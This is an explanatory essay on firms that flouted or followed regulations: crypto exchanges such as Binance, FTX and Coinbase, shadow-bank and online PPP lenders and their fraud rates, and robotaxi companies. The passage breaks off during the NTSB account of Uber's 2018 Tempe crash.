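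Billions of dollars of the haul were already in bitcoin and ether. Investigators can follow those coins for as long as the ledgers exist, but they can't recover them without a private key or a business willing to freeze the coins. Many exchanges now check their customers and would refuse such money, but others don't. TRM Labs found that flows between sanctioned entities and centralised exchanges fell by nearly 30% from 2024 to 2025, while flows through decentralised services and those with weak or no identity checks more than tripled.

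Criminals have therefore lost much of the anonymity they expected from Bitcoin, but they can still collect large sums from another continent. Many are now safe because they live where foreign police can't arrest them, and international cooperation has been slow to change that. The Counter Ransomware Initiative, a group of 76 countries and organisations, held a summit in Singapore in October 2026 and published no joint statement, as *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?* (2026) reports.

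## Crypto exchanges that skipped the rules and those that followed them, 2010 to 2026

Tracing a stolen bitcoin to an exchange helps the police only if the exchange knows its customer's name, and for years many exchanges didn't ask for it. Identity checks cost money and put customers off, so an exchange that skipped them could hope to grow faster than one that complied. Among four exchanges that took very different approaches, Mt. Gox and FTX collapsed, Binance became the world's largest while breaking American law, and Coinbase applied for licences early.

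### What an exchange does and what the rules require

A customer sends money or coins to an exchange, which credits an account in its own database. When two customers trade, the exchange changes their balances and charges a fee. Usually nothing happens on the blockchain until somebody withdraws. The customer therefore holds a claim on the exchange, much like a bank deposit but without deposit insurance. Exchanges also have a network effect like PayPal's, because buyers prefer a market with many sellers.

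The main rules cover three things:

- **Licences.** In March 2013 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, declared that exchanges were money transmitters. They had to register with it, and most states required a licence as well. New York added a special "BitLicense" in 2015.
- **Identity checks.** A registered exchange must verify its customers, report suspicious payments and refuse people under sanctions.
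- **Separation of customers' money.** The exchange must keep customers' assets apart from its own and not spend them. Japan made this compulsory in 2017, but for most of the period the United States had no federal rule of this kind written for crypto exchanges.

| | Mt. Gox | FTX | Binance | Coinbase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 2010 | 2019 | 2017 | 2012 |
| Licences | Registered in the US in 2013, after a seizure | Held several, ran its main business from the Bahamas | Served Americans without registering | Registered in the US in 2013, then state by state |
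| Customers' deposits | Hackers stole most of them | FTX lent them to its founder's trading firm | Prosecutors did not allege theft | No known misuse |
| Heaviest penalty | Suspended sentence for the chief executive | 25 years in prison for the founder | $4.3 billion | $100 million settlement |
| Share of trading, November 2026 | None | None | 42% | 9.6% |

### Mt. Gox and FTX

Mt. Gox, based in Tokyo, dominated the early market. *Beware the Middleman* (Moore and Christin, 2013) puts its average volume at 43,230 bitcoins a day, which is about 76% of the total if you add up the paper's averages for the 22 exchanges still open in January 2013. In May 2013 US agents seized about $5 million of Mt. Gox's money because it hadn't registered. Customers then struggled to withdraw dollars, and rivals overtook the exchange before it failed.

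On 28 February 2014 Mt. Gox filed for bankruptcy, saying it had lost about 850,000 bitcoins, 750,000 of them belonging to customers. It later found 200,000 in an old wallet. According to American prosecutors, hackers had been taking coins since September 2011, so Mt. Gox was probably insolvent for much of its time as market leader. A Japanese court convicted its chief executive, Mark Karpelès, of falsifying records but acquitted him of embezzlement.

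Customers waited ten years for repayment. In July 2024 the trustee began handing out about 142,000 bitcoins, or 19% of what customers had lost. Bitcoin's price had risen from about $550 in 2014 to $60,000, so the bitcoins they recovered were worth about twenty times what all their lost bitcoins had been worth in 2014.

Judging by FTX, a licence is weak evidence that a firm is careful. FTX was one of the three largest exchanges by 2022 and held licences in several countries. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, lobbied in Washington for regulation. But FTX secretly let Alameda Research, a trading firm he owned, borrow customers' deposits. In November 2022 customers tried to withdraw about $6 billion in three days. FTX ran out of money and filed for bankruptcy about $8 billion short.

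FTX's bankruptcy plan promised most creditors about 119% of their claims, but the court had fixed those claims at November 2022 prices, when a bitcoin was worth $16,871. A customer with one bitcoin could therefore expect about $20,000 when payments began in February 2025. By then a bitcoin cost about $95,000, so the customer would recover 21% of the coin, hardly better than at Mt. Gox.

Customers of FTX's Japanese subsidiary fared much better. Japan had begun licensing exchanges after Mt. Gox failed, and it required them to keep customers' assets separate from their own. Because the subsidiary had done this, its customers could withdraw their assets starting in February 2023. Other FTX customers waited at least two years longer. The subsidiary and the rest of FTX had the same owner and went through the same collapse, so this is fairly good evidence that the separation rule works.

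### How Binance grew and what it paid

Binance opened in July 2017 and became the largest exchange by volume about six months later. Until mid-2021, customers could withdraw up to two bitcoins a day after giving only an email address. Binance also offered more than a hundred coins when Coinbase offered about four. Coinbase therefore grew more slowly partly because it was cautious about which coins to sell, not just because it waited for licences.

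Binance knew it was breaking the law. Its chief compliance officer wrote in a 2018 message, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later quoted in court, that it was running an unlicensed securities exchange in the United States. According to the Department of Justice, the founder, Changpeng Zhao, told staff it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission", very close to the strategy Pollman and Barry describe. Several large competitors had registered, so Binance was reckless by the standards of the time.

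In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to violating sanctions, transmitting money without a licence and failing to prevent money laundering. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion and accept an outside monitor. Its chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty, resigned, paid $50 million and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

Prosecutors put Binance's profit from American users between August 2017 and October 2022 at over $1.6 billion. The penalty was severe by that measure, at about 2.7 times the profit. But American users had also made Binance a busier market, which helped it attract customers in other countries, and the penalty didn't take those customers away.

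Binance's share of spot trading (buying and selling coins themselves rather than contracts on their future price) fell from over half in early 2023, after FTX had collapsed, to about a third by September, according to the data company CCData. Most of that fall came before the plea. American regulators began suing Binance in March, but Binance also ended a popular offer of free trading that month, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to legal action.

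Binance later regained market share. Its share of spot trading on the ten largest exchanges rose from 38.7% in the second quarter of 2026 to 42.7% in the third, according to EconoTimes' *Binance’s Q3 Spot Market Share Rose to 42.7%, CoinGecko Says* (2026). CoinGecko's figures cover a different set of exchanges from CCData's, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but Binance was clearly still first.

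### What Coinbase got for its licences

Coinbase registered with FinCEN in 2013, collected state licences over the following years, and received its BitLicense in January 2017. Regulators still took action against it. In January 2023 Coinbase agreed to a $100 million settlement with New York's financial regulator because it had let more than 100,000 alerts about suspicious transactions pile up. Half was a penalty and half was to be spent on compliance. That June the SEC sued both Coinbase and Binance, one day apart, for running unregistered exchanges. The SEC dropped both cases in 2025.

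Coinbase benefited from its reputation with institutions. When American funds that hold bitcoin began trading in January 2024, most of them chose Coinbase to store their coins.

Coinbase's share of crypto trading rose to 10.7% in the third quarter of 2026, its fourth quarterly gain in a row, according to 品傳媒's *Coinbase第三季財報淨利7.19億美元 交易收入年減44%股價重挫* (2026). But its revenue fell 35% from a year earlier, to about $1.2 billion, as prices became unusually calm and people traded less. Nearly all of its $719 million profit came from a rise in the value of coins it owned. Excluding such gains, profit was $77.7 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Coinbase Q3 2026* (2026).

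Coinbase's spot volume that quarter was $134.5 billion. Binance had 42.7% of the $1.65 trillion traded on the ten largest exchanges, or about $705 billion, which was more than five times Coinbase's volume.

### After the theft of October 2026

The theft of more than $6 billion from Binance on 29 October tested whether customers would finally leave. White (2026), in *Attacker gets away with up to $3 billion from Binance*, explains that the thieves emptied "hot" wallets, whose keys are on internet-connected computers so that withdrawals can be automatic. Exchanges keep most coins in "cold" wallets, whose keys are offline. Issuers froze some of the stolen stablecoins, but Binance's insurance fund of about $1.3 billion was still smaller than White's lowest estimate of what the attacker controlled afterward.

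Binance's market share fell from about 48% before the theft to 42% in the week after it, while OKX's rose from 11% to 14% and Coinbase's from 9% to 9.6%. The figures come from the analytics firm Kaiko, as reported in Al Bayan's *«بينانس» تفقد جزءاً من حصتها السوقية.. والمنافسون يقتنصون الفرص* (2026). Part of the fall may reflect the days when Binance had suspended its services.

Coinbase gained only a tenth of what Binance lost. OKX gained half of what Binance lost, although it had pleaded guilty in February 2025 to transmitting money in the United States without a licence and agreed to pay more than $500 million. Apparently, customers who left Binance either weren't looking for the exchange with the cleanest record or lived in countries where Coinbase was less convenient.

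Investors didn't treat the theft as good news for Coinbase either. Its shares fell about 12% on 30 October, although it had reported results the evening before and technology shares were falling generally.

By 5 November, Binance said it had replaced 98% of the stolen coins. But Daodu (2026) cautions in *Binance Has Replaced 98% of the Hacked Coins* that outsiders still couldn't verify Binance's main proof.

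### How much of the trading was real?

Market shares are calculated from trading volumes that the exchanges report themselves. An exchange can inflate its volume through wash trading, in which the same party is on both sides of a trade. Wash trading costs the exchange almost nothing, and a high volume moves it up the rankings that new customers consult.

*Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong and colleagues, 2021) uses several statistical tests to look for fake trades. One uses Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many natural sets of numbers. The digit d should come first with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% of trade sizes should start with a 1 and about 5% with a 9. A program that invents trades may not reproduce this pattern.

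By this test, an average of 16.3% of the volume on unregulated exchanges was fake, with 12.9% on the more prominent ones and 18.5% on the rest. The deviation on regulated exchanges was 3.1%, which the researchers interpreted as no wash trading. They consider 16.3% a lower bound because a more sophisticated program could generate fake trades with realistic digits.

Their main method produced a far higher average, over 70%. People tend to trade round amounts, such as 0.5 bitcoins, while programs often don't. The researchers treated the mix on regulated exchanges as normal and counted the excess of unrounded amounts on unregulated exchanges as fake. This could overstate fake trading if unregulated exchanges attract more customers who trade by computer.

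Suppose that unregulated exchanges report $90 billion of trades and regulated ones report $10 billion, so the regulated share appears to be 10%. If 16.3% of the unregulated volume is fake, the true regulated share is 10 ÷ (10 + 75.3), or 11.7%. If 70% is fake, the true share is 10 ÷ (10 + 27), or 27%. On the higher estimate, the exchanges that followed the rules had lost far less ground than the reported figures implied.

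Even if 70% of Binance's trading volume in the third quarter of 2026 had been fake, its real volume would have been about $211 billion, still more than Coinbase's $134.5 billion. There is no particular evidence that this much of Binance's volume was fake.

### The exchanges that people forget

Mt. Gox, FTX, Binance and Coinbase are famous because they were large, so they are a poor guide to how exchanges usually fare. Moore and Christin made the first systematic count of exchange closures. *Revisiting the Risks of Bitcoin Currency Exchange Closure* (Moore, Christin and Szurdi, 2018) extended it to 2015, and *Cryptocurrency Exchange Closure Revisited (Again)* (Mukherjee and Moore, 2022) covered a much larger group of exchanges.

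| | Moore and Christin | Moore and colleagues | Mukherjee and Moore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 40 | 80 | 822 |
| Period | 2010 to January 2013 | 2010 to March 2015 | 2010 to 2022 |
| Closed | 18 (45%) | 38 (48%) | 327 (40%) |
| Repayment after closure, where known | 6 claimed to repay, 5 did not | 5 in full, 5 in part, 6 nothing | Not studied |
| Linked to closing | Low volume | Low volume, a breach, more competitors | Trading only crypto, accepting Americans, few coins |

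The second sample includes most of the first, so the two similar closure rates aren't independent evidence. Nobody knows what happened to customers at 22 of the 38 closed exchanges in the 2018 study. That study also counts Mt. Gox as having repaid nothing, which was correct at the time.

Moore and Christin estimated the risk of closure with a formula:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(−0.173 × log₂(volume) + 0.857 × breach + 0.004 × AML)

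Here h(t) is the risk that an exchange still open on day t closes that day, and h₀(t) is the baseline risk. "Breach" is 1 if the exchange has suffered a security breach and 0 otherwise. "AML" is a score for how fully the exchange's home country has adopted international rules against money laundering. Doubling the volume multiplies the risk by e^(−0.173) ≈ 0.84, a fall of 16%. Neither breaches nor the AML score had a statistically significant effect.

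Large exchanges were less likely to close but more attractive to thieves. The researchers estimated that an exchange handling 275 bitcoins a day had a 20% chance of being breached within its first year, compared with 70% for one handling 5,570.

The formula was of limited use for predicting whether a particular exchange would close. Mt. Gox's estimated risk was about half the baseline, and that of Intersango, a British exchange, was slightly less, yet both had closed by the end of March 2014. Vircurex, which had a predicted 20% chance of surviving its first year, was still open in 2015.

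With more data, the link between breaches and closure became clear. Moore and colleagues tracked each exchange quarter by quarter and found that 10 of the 27 quarters with a breach ended in closure (37%), compared with 28 of the 520 without one (5%). After they allowed for volume and the passage of time, the odds of closing were about 13 times higher in a quarter with a breach. But they counted theft by the operators themselves as a breach, and in those cases the breach didn't cause the closure in the ordinary sense, because the owners may have been planning to disappear with the money.

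Both early studies used the AML score of an exchange's country and didn't measure whether the exchange itself obeyed the rules. The score didn't predict closure in either study. Offering customers two-factor login, a basic precaution, wasn't a significant predictor of closure either.

Mukherjee and Moore found that exchanges handling only cryptocurrencies had about 60% greater odds of closing than those that also handled ordinary money. Crypto-only exchanges need no bank and can more easily avoid regulators, so this suggests that avoiding rules is dangerous. But exchanges that accepted American customers, and so faced some of the strictest regulators, also had 48% greater odds of closing. The difference between crypto-only exchanges and the rest was very large in data up to May 2021 but much smaller by the end of 2022, apparently because many exchanges that handled ordinary money failed in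 the turmoil between those dates.

Even these studies still have some survivorship bias. Mukherjee and Moore relied mainly on a website that didn't start until December 2016, and another site listed more than 1,000 exchanges that the first had missed. The missing exchanges may well include many that opened and closed before anyone recorded them.

### The banks arrive through stablecoins and custody

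Large American banks mostly stayed out of crypto until 2025, partly out of caution and partly because rules stopped banks that wanted to enter. U.S. Bank began storing bitcoin for investment funds in 2021. In 2022, the SEC told companies to record customers' coins as liabilities on their own balance sheets. Banks must hold capital against their balance sheets, so storing coins became very expensive, and U.S. Bank stopped taking new business. The SEC withdrew the guidance in January 2025, and the bank resumed that September.

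The other opening was the GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025. It lets banks issue stablecoins through subsidiaries and lets other companies issue them with a licence. Issuers must back every token with a dollar of safe assets, such as cash or short-term government debt, and may not pay interest to holders. The law takes effect no later than January 2027.

The banks lost a good deal of income by waiting. A stablecoin issuer earns interest on its reserves and pays holders nothing, which is very profitable when interest rates are high. Tether, the largest issuer, reported a profit of about $13 billion for 2024. Coinbase shares in the income from USDC, a stablecoin issued by Circle, and customers kept an average of $22 billion of it on Coinbase in the third quarter of 2026. 品傳媒 reports that stablecoins brought Coinbase $307 million that quarter, about 25% of its revenue. Coinbase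 also won most of the custody business for the bitcoin funds while the SEC's guidance kept banks away.

The banks that moved into crypto early fared badly. Silvergate, a small Californian bank, specialised in serving crypto firms. After FTX failed, its deposits from those firms fell from $11.9 billion to $3.8 billion in one quarter. It had to sell assets at a loss and announced in March 2023 that it would close. Regulators shut Signature Bank, which also had many crypto customers, the same week. A large bank lost much less by missing several years of stablecoin income than it would have lost by failing.

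The banks can probably still win back some of the market because they have the customers and the licences. But entering late is harder in stablecoins than in custody, since people prefer a token that others already accept.

### Did the penalties come too late?

Cautious exchanges did lose ground to Binance. It operated for more than six years before pleading guilty, and by then it had a network effect that the penalty left intact. Zhao, its founder, kept his shares, and someone deciding whether to copy him might reasonably think they were worth four months in prison.

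The studies found closure rates of 40 to 48% among exchanges, which is a reason not to treat Binance as typical of careless ones. But careful exchanges closed too, and the best-supported reason for closing was being small. The studies don't show how many of the closed exchanges had been careless, or whether those exchanges would have stayed open longer if they had followed the rules.

The kind of rule a firm broke seems to have mattered more. Binance broke rules that protect the public from money launderers. Its customers had little reason to mind, and some probably preferred an exchange that ignored those rules. Mt. Gox and FTX failed to look after their customers' deposits, and both collapsed once enough people asked for their money. FTX collapsed after withdrawals of about $6 billion in three days. When Binance reopened withdrawals on 1 November 2026, customers took out a net $5.6 billion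 before deposits overtook withdrawals two days later. Binance kept paying them, and the net outflow was only about 3% of the $171 billion in assets that it reported, according to CBS News' *Binance customers withdraw more than $4.6 billion after crypto heist*.

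## Online lenders against banks: US mortgages and pandemic loans

Binance grew quickly while ignoring rules that its competitors followed, but it also offered more coins, so it is hard to tell how much of its growth came from ignoring the rules. Two studies of American lending provide better evidence by comparing thousands of places and millions of loans. In mortgages, lenders outside the banking system gained market share largely because the strictest rules applied only to banks. In an emergency loan programme during the COVID-19 pandemic, online lenders earned fees while the government bore the losses.

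### Four new burdens on mortgage banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators tightened rules that mostly apply to institutions that take deposits. They changed little for mortgage lenders that take no deposits, which economists call shadow banks. Shadow banks' share of new home loans nearly doubled from 2007 to 2015. Some, such as Quicken Loans, approved borrowers and set interest rates online.

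Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*, asked how much of this growth came from regulation and how much from technology. Regulatory arbitrage means moving business to the kind of firm that the rules burden least. Firms can profit from this without breaking or trying to change the law, unlike the start-ups that Pollman and Barry describe.

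The rules tightened in the same years that online lending spread, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the two. The researchers instead used four changes that hit some banks harder than others:

- Banks had to fund more of their lending with shareholders' money, and those that were short of it cut back.
- Lenders often sell a mortgage but keep the right to collect the payments for a fee. New rules made this right count for less towards the capital a bank must hold.
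- Lawsuits over the financial crisis fell mainly on banks.
- The Office of Thrift Supervision closed, and the lenders it had overseen moved to another regulator, which the researchers count as a heavier burden.

Each county has its own mix of banks, so each change affected some counties more than others. Suppose shadow banks gain 15 percentage points of market share where a new rule hit the local banks hard, and 10 points where it hardly mattered. Borrowers in both groups of counties could use the same websites, so technology could explain the 10 points but probably not the other 5. In all four tests, banks shrank more where their burden had grown more, and shadow banks took over part of the business.

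In slides on the study, Buchak and colleagues use the lawsuit test to compare 3,117 counties. They estimate that shadow banks gained 6.5 points more in a county with average exposure to lawsuits than in one with none. Once they also account for the market share of big banks, their figures imply a difference of only about 2.3 points. Big banks were presumably the main targets of the lawsuits, so the effect of the lawsuits is hard to separate from the effect of bank size.

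To isolate the effect of technology, the researchers compared online lenders with other shadow banks, which faced the same rules. The online lenders' interest rates were 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points higher, which adds about $300 a year on a $200,000 mortgage. Borrowers were apparently paying for convenience. The online lenders also seemed to judge borrowers differently. Credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the home's value explained 30% of the variation in other shadow banks' rates, but 14% of the variation in online lenders' rates.

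Finally, the researchers modeled the whole market to estimate how much shadow banks would still have grown without the new regulation or without the new technology. Regulation accounted for roughly 60% of the growth and technology for roughly 30%. In an earlier version, Buchak and colleagues put the shares at 55% and 35%. The numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but regulation's share is much larger than technology's in both versions.

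The banks lost ground to less regulated competitors, but this was hardly a case of reckless lenders beating cautious ones. The banks' own conduct had brought about much of the regulation they were following. *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* (Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan, 2021) cites over $137 billion in government fines and settlements as partial evidence of how much mortgage fraud traditional banks had facilitated. Shadow banks did not have to follow rules written for banks. In the slides, shadow banks' loans were only 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points more likely to default.

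That small difference comes from data on loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big government-backed buyers of mortgages. Shadow banks also made about three quarters of the loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a particularly risky part of the market. Buchak and colleagues concluded that lightly regulated lenders were issuing large guarantees on behalf of taxpayers. Seru (2019), one of the four researchers, later argued in a lecture that regulators should study a policy's effects on banks and shadow banks together, because a rule that makes banks safer may move the risk elsewhere.

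### Online lenders in the Paycheck Protection Program

Taxpayers also backed the loans in the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), which Congress created in March 2020 to keep small businesses from laying off workers. Private lenders took the applications and paid out the money. A business could borrow 2.5 times its average monthly payroll, counting at most $100,000 a year per worker, so a self-employed person could get up to $20,833. The government forgave the loan if the borrower spent it on wages and other approved costs.

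Banks moved faster than online lenders at first. Online lenders made 1.4% of the pandemic loans in the first week of April 2020 and 7.6% in the last week of the first round. Their share rose to 49.1% at the end of the second round that August, fell below 20% when the third round opened in January 2021, and passed 70% by the end of April. These figures are from the August 2021 version of Griffin and colleagues' study, which covers 10.7 million loans.

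This is the opposite of Schneier's account, in which the careless side starts first. Banks could start quickly because they already had business customers. Online lenders grew later by serving people banks didn't know. They also benefited from a rule change that took effect on 3 March 2021 and let many self-employed people borrow based on their gross income instead of their profit.

The 70% figure also overstates how much ground the banks lost, because online lenders made smaller loans, averaging $27,000 against $91,000 at banks. Over the period the study covers, online lenders made 29% of the loans but lent only about 11% of the money.

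### The four warning signs

Griffin and colleagues, at the University of Texas at Austin, looked for suspicious loans by matching the government's public list of borrowers with other databases. They used four main warning signs:

1. The borrower claimed to be a company but didn't appear in state business registers, had already dissolved, or had registered after the programme's cut-off date of 15 February 2020.
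2. Several businesses at one home address received loans in the same stage of the programme. One modest house near Chicago received 14.
3. The loan implied pay of more than three times the local average for the industry.
4. The borrower reported at least three more jobs to a separate disaster programme, which paid $1,000 per job up to $10,000, than to the PPP. Many claimed ten employees there and only one here.

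In the August 2021 version, 31.4% of online lenders' loans had at least one warning sign, compared with 11.6% of banks' loans. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that online lenders had made 52% of the questionable loans. The later version has lower rates. *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*, an article from the researchers' business school, Texas McCombs, gives 23% for online lenders and 12% for all lenders. It also says online loans were three times as likely as bank loans to look suspicious, which implies about 8% for banks.

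The researchers checked the signs against other evidence. In a sample of 150,000 individuals, online lenders' borrowers were more than 3.5 times as likely to have a felony record. Some groups of loans were also absurd. *Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin*, given to Congress in July 2022, describes 938 loans of $20,000 each for crop farming in downtown Chicago.

Two established online lenders, Square and Intuit, had some of the lowest rates of suspicious loans, so lending online was not in itself the problem. In the published version, Griffin and colleagues found that suspicious lending by online lenders in 2021 was four times the level at the start, so haste in the first weeks of the pandemic doesn't explain the problem either. These lenders' rate rose over time, unlike PayPal's fraud rate, which fell as the company gained experience.

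### Fees for the lender, losses for the government

PayPal bore its own fraud losses, but PPP lenders mostly didn't. The government took the loss on a fraudulent loan if the lender had followed the programme's rules. Lenders collected fees of up to 5% of a loan, or a higher percentage if the loan was small, for a total of $38 billion.

A 5% fee on a $20,000 loan earns the lender $1,000. If the lender bore the losses from fraud, it would lose money on average once more than one loan in 20 was fraudulent, ignoring other costs. When the government bears the losses, the lender earns $1,000 whether or not the loan is fraudulent, and every check it adds reduces its profit. A risk manager at Kabbage, an online lender, told his staff that "the risk here is not ours – it is SBA's risk", referring to the Small Business Administration, which ran the PPP.

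The manager's message is among the internal documents in a December 2022 staff report by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. Kabbage cut its fraud review teams by about half between May and June 2020. The report also covers Womply and Blueacorn, which processed applications for lenders and together handled nearly a third of the PPP loans funded in 2021. One of Womply's partners described Womply's systems as held together with "duct tape and gum". Blueacorn spent $8.6 million on preventing fraud, less than 1% of its fees, and told reviewers to take under 30 seconds per application.

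Womply and Blueacorn were reckless by the standards of the time. Several lenders complained to Womply about obvious fraud, and Womply's chief executive resisted giving information to federal investigators.

But banks had the same guarantee and far fewer suspicious loans. The guarantee made carelessness profitable for both, so something else must have made banks more careful. They knew many of their borrowers, already had staff to check for money laundering, and answered to regulators who could punish them. The online lender Bluevine also started with high fraud rates. Its partner, Celtic Bank, was under federal supervision and pressed it to add new software and manual checks, and fraud then fell steeply. Yet Celtic's chief executive wanted the industry to push the SBA to accept the fraud risk.

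Fraud on this scale didn't require private lenders, either. The SBA ran the disaster loan programme itself, and *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan, 2024) reports that the agency's inspector general considered $136 billion of that money, or 33%, potentially fraudulent. The inspector general's total for both programmes was just over $200 billion, which leaves roughly $64 billion, or 8%, for the PPP. The agency was paying out taxpayers' money in a hurry, and no official would personally bear the loss.

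### Were the loans really fraudulent?

The researchers themselves point out that a warning sign isn't proof of fraud. The most detailed criticism comes from the economist Jeff Dominitz, in a paper that Blueacorn paid for. *Using Metrics of Potential Misreporting to Assess the Extent of PPP Fraud* (Dominitz, 2022) argues that the signs pick out very small businesses, whether or not they are honest. Over 90% of Blueacorn's borrowers gave a home address, compared with 42% of banks' borrowers, and 99.8% of them reported a single job. Nobody had checked how many of the flagged loans were fraudulent, or how many fraudulent loans had not been flagged.

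The estimated number of questionable loans also changed, from 1.8 million, worth $76 billion, in August 2021 to 2.1 million in October and 1.5 million in December. Griffin's estimate in testimony was 1.41 million, worth $64.2 billion.

Part of the criticism is right. Among loans subject to the pay test, 47.8% of online lenders' loans failed it in the August version, compared with 10.2% of banks' loans, a gap of 37.6 percentage points. When the researchers adjusted for location, industry, type of business, loan size and number of jobs, the gap shrank by three quarters, to 9.4 points. This adjustment may be too large, because loan size and the number of jobs determine the implied pay. The 2021 rule on gross income could also have made some honest freelancers look overpaid.

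Still, the adjusted rate was nearly twice the banks' rate, and the other signs also suggested more fraud at online lenders. According to Coleman Report's *SBA Hot Topic Tuesday*, the SBA's inspector general later found that PPP lenders other than banks made suspected fraudulent loans at more than five times the rate of traditional banks. Online lenders probably let through much more fraud than banks, but how much more is uncertain.

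The other defence is that these lenders served people banks had ignored. An industry newsletter, Future Nexus, cites Federal Reserve figures in which over 90% of large banks' PPP lending went to existing clients, compared with 30% for online lenders. The 2024 paper by Griffin and colleagues cites three studies in which minority-owned businesses were less likely to get PPP loans from traditional lenders, and online lenders narrowed the gap. One of Kabbage's founders told Morning Consult that too many checks would have shut out people who needed help.

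This is a real benefit, and banks' caution hurt the businesses they left out. But lenders may not have needed to run so few checks to reach those businesses. Square and Intuit had low rates of suspicious loans, although they had the advantage of already knowing many small businesses. Another study that Griffin and colleagues cite found that stricter paperwork for loans above $150,000 reduced fraud in 2021 without an undue burden, though a freelancer may have fewer documents to show. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, also alleged that over 60% of Womply's applications never led to a loan.

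### Did being caught cost more than they earned?

| Company | PPP fees | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Womply | Over $2 billion | SBA suspension; $26 million settlement |
| Blueacorn | Over $1 billion | SBA suspension; both founders sentenced to 10 years in prison |
| Kabbage | Over $217 million | Bankruptcy; government claim of up to $120 million |
| Cross River, Capital Plus and Harvest | Over $900 million each | SBA investigation |

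The fees overlap, because lenders passed some of theirs on. Capital Plus, for example, paid over $385 million to Blueacorn.

Womply came out far ahead. Its settlement with the FTC, which also covered its chief executive, cost about 1.3% of its fees, and its gross profit in 2021 was $1.8 billion. The SBA suspended Womply and Blueacorn from working with it in December 2022, but the PPP had ended 19 months earlier, so the suspension could matter only if they wanted to join a later programme. At the time, the agency was considering opening its permanent loan programme to more online lenders, according to American Banker's *As PPP fraud concerns multiply, SBA launches probe of banks and fintechs*.

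Kabbage sold most of its business to American Express in October 2020, and the remaining company went bankrupt two years later. In a 2024 settlement, it admitted errors in calculating borrowers' payrolls, according to the Justice Department's *Kabbage Inc. Agrees to Resolve Allegations*. The government alleged that these errors had inflated tens of thousands of loans. The settlement is for up to $120 million, which is only 55% of Kabbage's fees, and the government has to share the company's remaining assets with other creditors. The government has also sued three former executives, alleging that they ignored the problems to maximise fees before the sale. The Justice Department noted that these were only allegations.

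Blueacorn's founders, the married couple Stephanie Hockridge and Nathan Reis, received the harshest punishment. The court sentenced Hockridge to ten years in prison and ordered her to repay over $63 million, according to the Justice Department's *Co-Founder of Paycheck Protection Program Lender Service Provider Sentenced to 10 Years* (2025). Reis pleaded guilty, received the same prison sentence and has to repay over $66 million, according to NTD's *Blueacorn Co-Founder Sentenced to 10 Years for $65 Million COVID-19 Relief Fraud* (2025). The two orders probably cover much the same losses. Few people would accept ten years in prison for the money, but the couple may still have come out ahead financially, since the House report estimated that they had taken over $120 million in fees.

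They were convicted of conspiring to obtain fraudulent loans. According to NTD, there were more than 530 of these, compared with the 1.7 million loans Blueacorn had reviewed. People running a company that merely failed to look for fraud would have been much less likely to go to prison.

The largest lenders have faced less enforcement. The SBA opened investigations into eight of them in 2022, including Cross River, Capital Plus and Harvest, but suspended none, according to Banking Dive. Recent enforcement has concentrated on borrowers. In April 2026 the SBA referred more than 560,000 suspected fraudsters, with loans worth $22 billion, to the Treasury for collection (SBA, 2026). The government has since barred about 870,000 people suspected of fraud from future federal loans, according to CBS News' *Vance announces about 870,000 people suspected of defrauding COVID-era programs barred*.

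Recklessness was profitable for most of these companies. They earned the fees within months, taxpayers bore the losses, and the penalties came years later and were mostly smaller than the fees. Unlike Binance, they didn't need to keep their customers, because the programme was about to end. The government could still change the result for some of them. Winston & Strawn's *DOJ Continues False Claims Act Enforcement of PPP Loans Into 2026* (2026) puts civil recoveries from all pandemic relief programmes at just over $820 million so far, and prosecutors still have until about 2031 to bring cases over the last PPP loans, because the limit is ten years.

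## Driverless taxis: Uber, Cruise, Waymo and Tesla, 2016 to 2026

Unlike the pandemic lenders, companies that run driverless taxis, or robotaxis, spend billions of dollars before they earn much, and a state can take their cars off the road within days of a crash. Uber and Cruise both left the business after their cars hit pedestrians. Waymo, which people usually regard as the careful company, now leads the American market. Its caution may explain that lead, but so may its long head start and very rich parent.

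### Uber and the crash in Tempe

In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without the permit that California required. About 20 other companies had one, including Tesla, Google and Mercedes-Benz, according to Mitchell (2016). Permit holders had to share crash data. Uber argued that it didn't need a permit because a human sat ready to take over. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona, where companies didn't have to apply for a permit. Uber counts as reckless on evidence from before the crash, because it refused to get a permit that its competitors had.

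On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

- **5.6 seconds before impact**, the software detected her. It classed her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and each time it changed its classification it discarded her earlier positions. It also had no way to represent a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, so it never predicted her path.
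- **1.2 seconds before**, it recognised that a collision was imminent. Avoiding it would have taken braking harder than 0.71 g, the most the software allowed. In such cases it held off braking for one second, in case the alarm was false or the human took over.
- **0.2 seconds before**, that second ran out. The software still didn't brake hard, because Uber had designed it not to do so merely to soften a crash.
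- **0.02 seconds before**, the human operator began to steer. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

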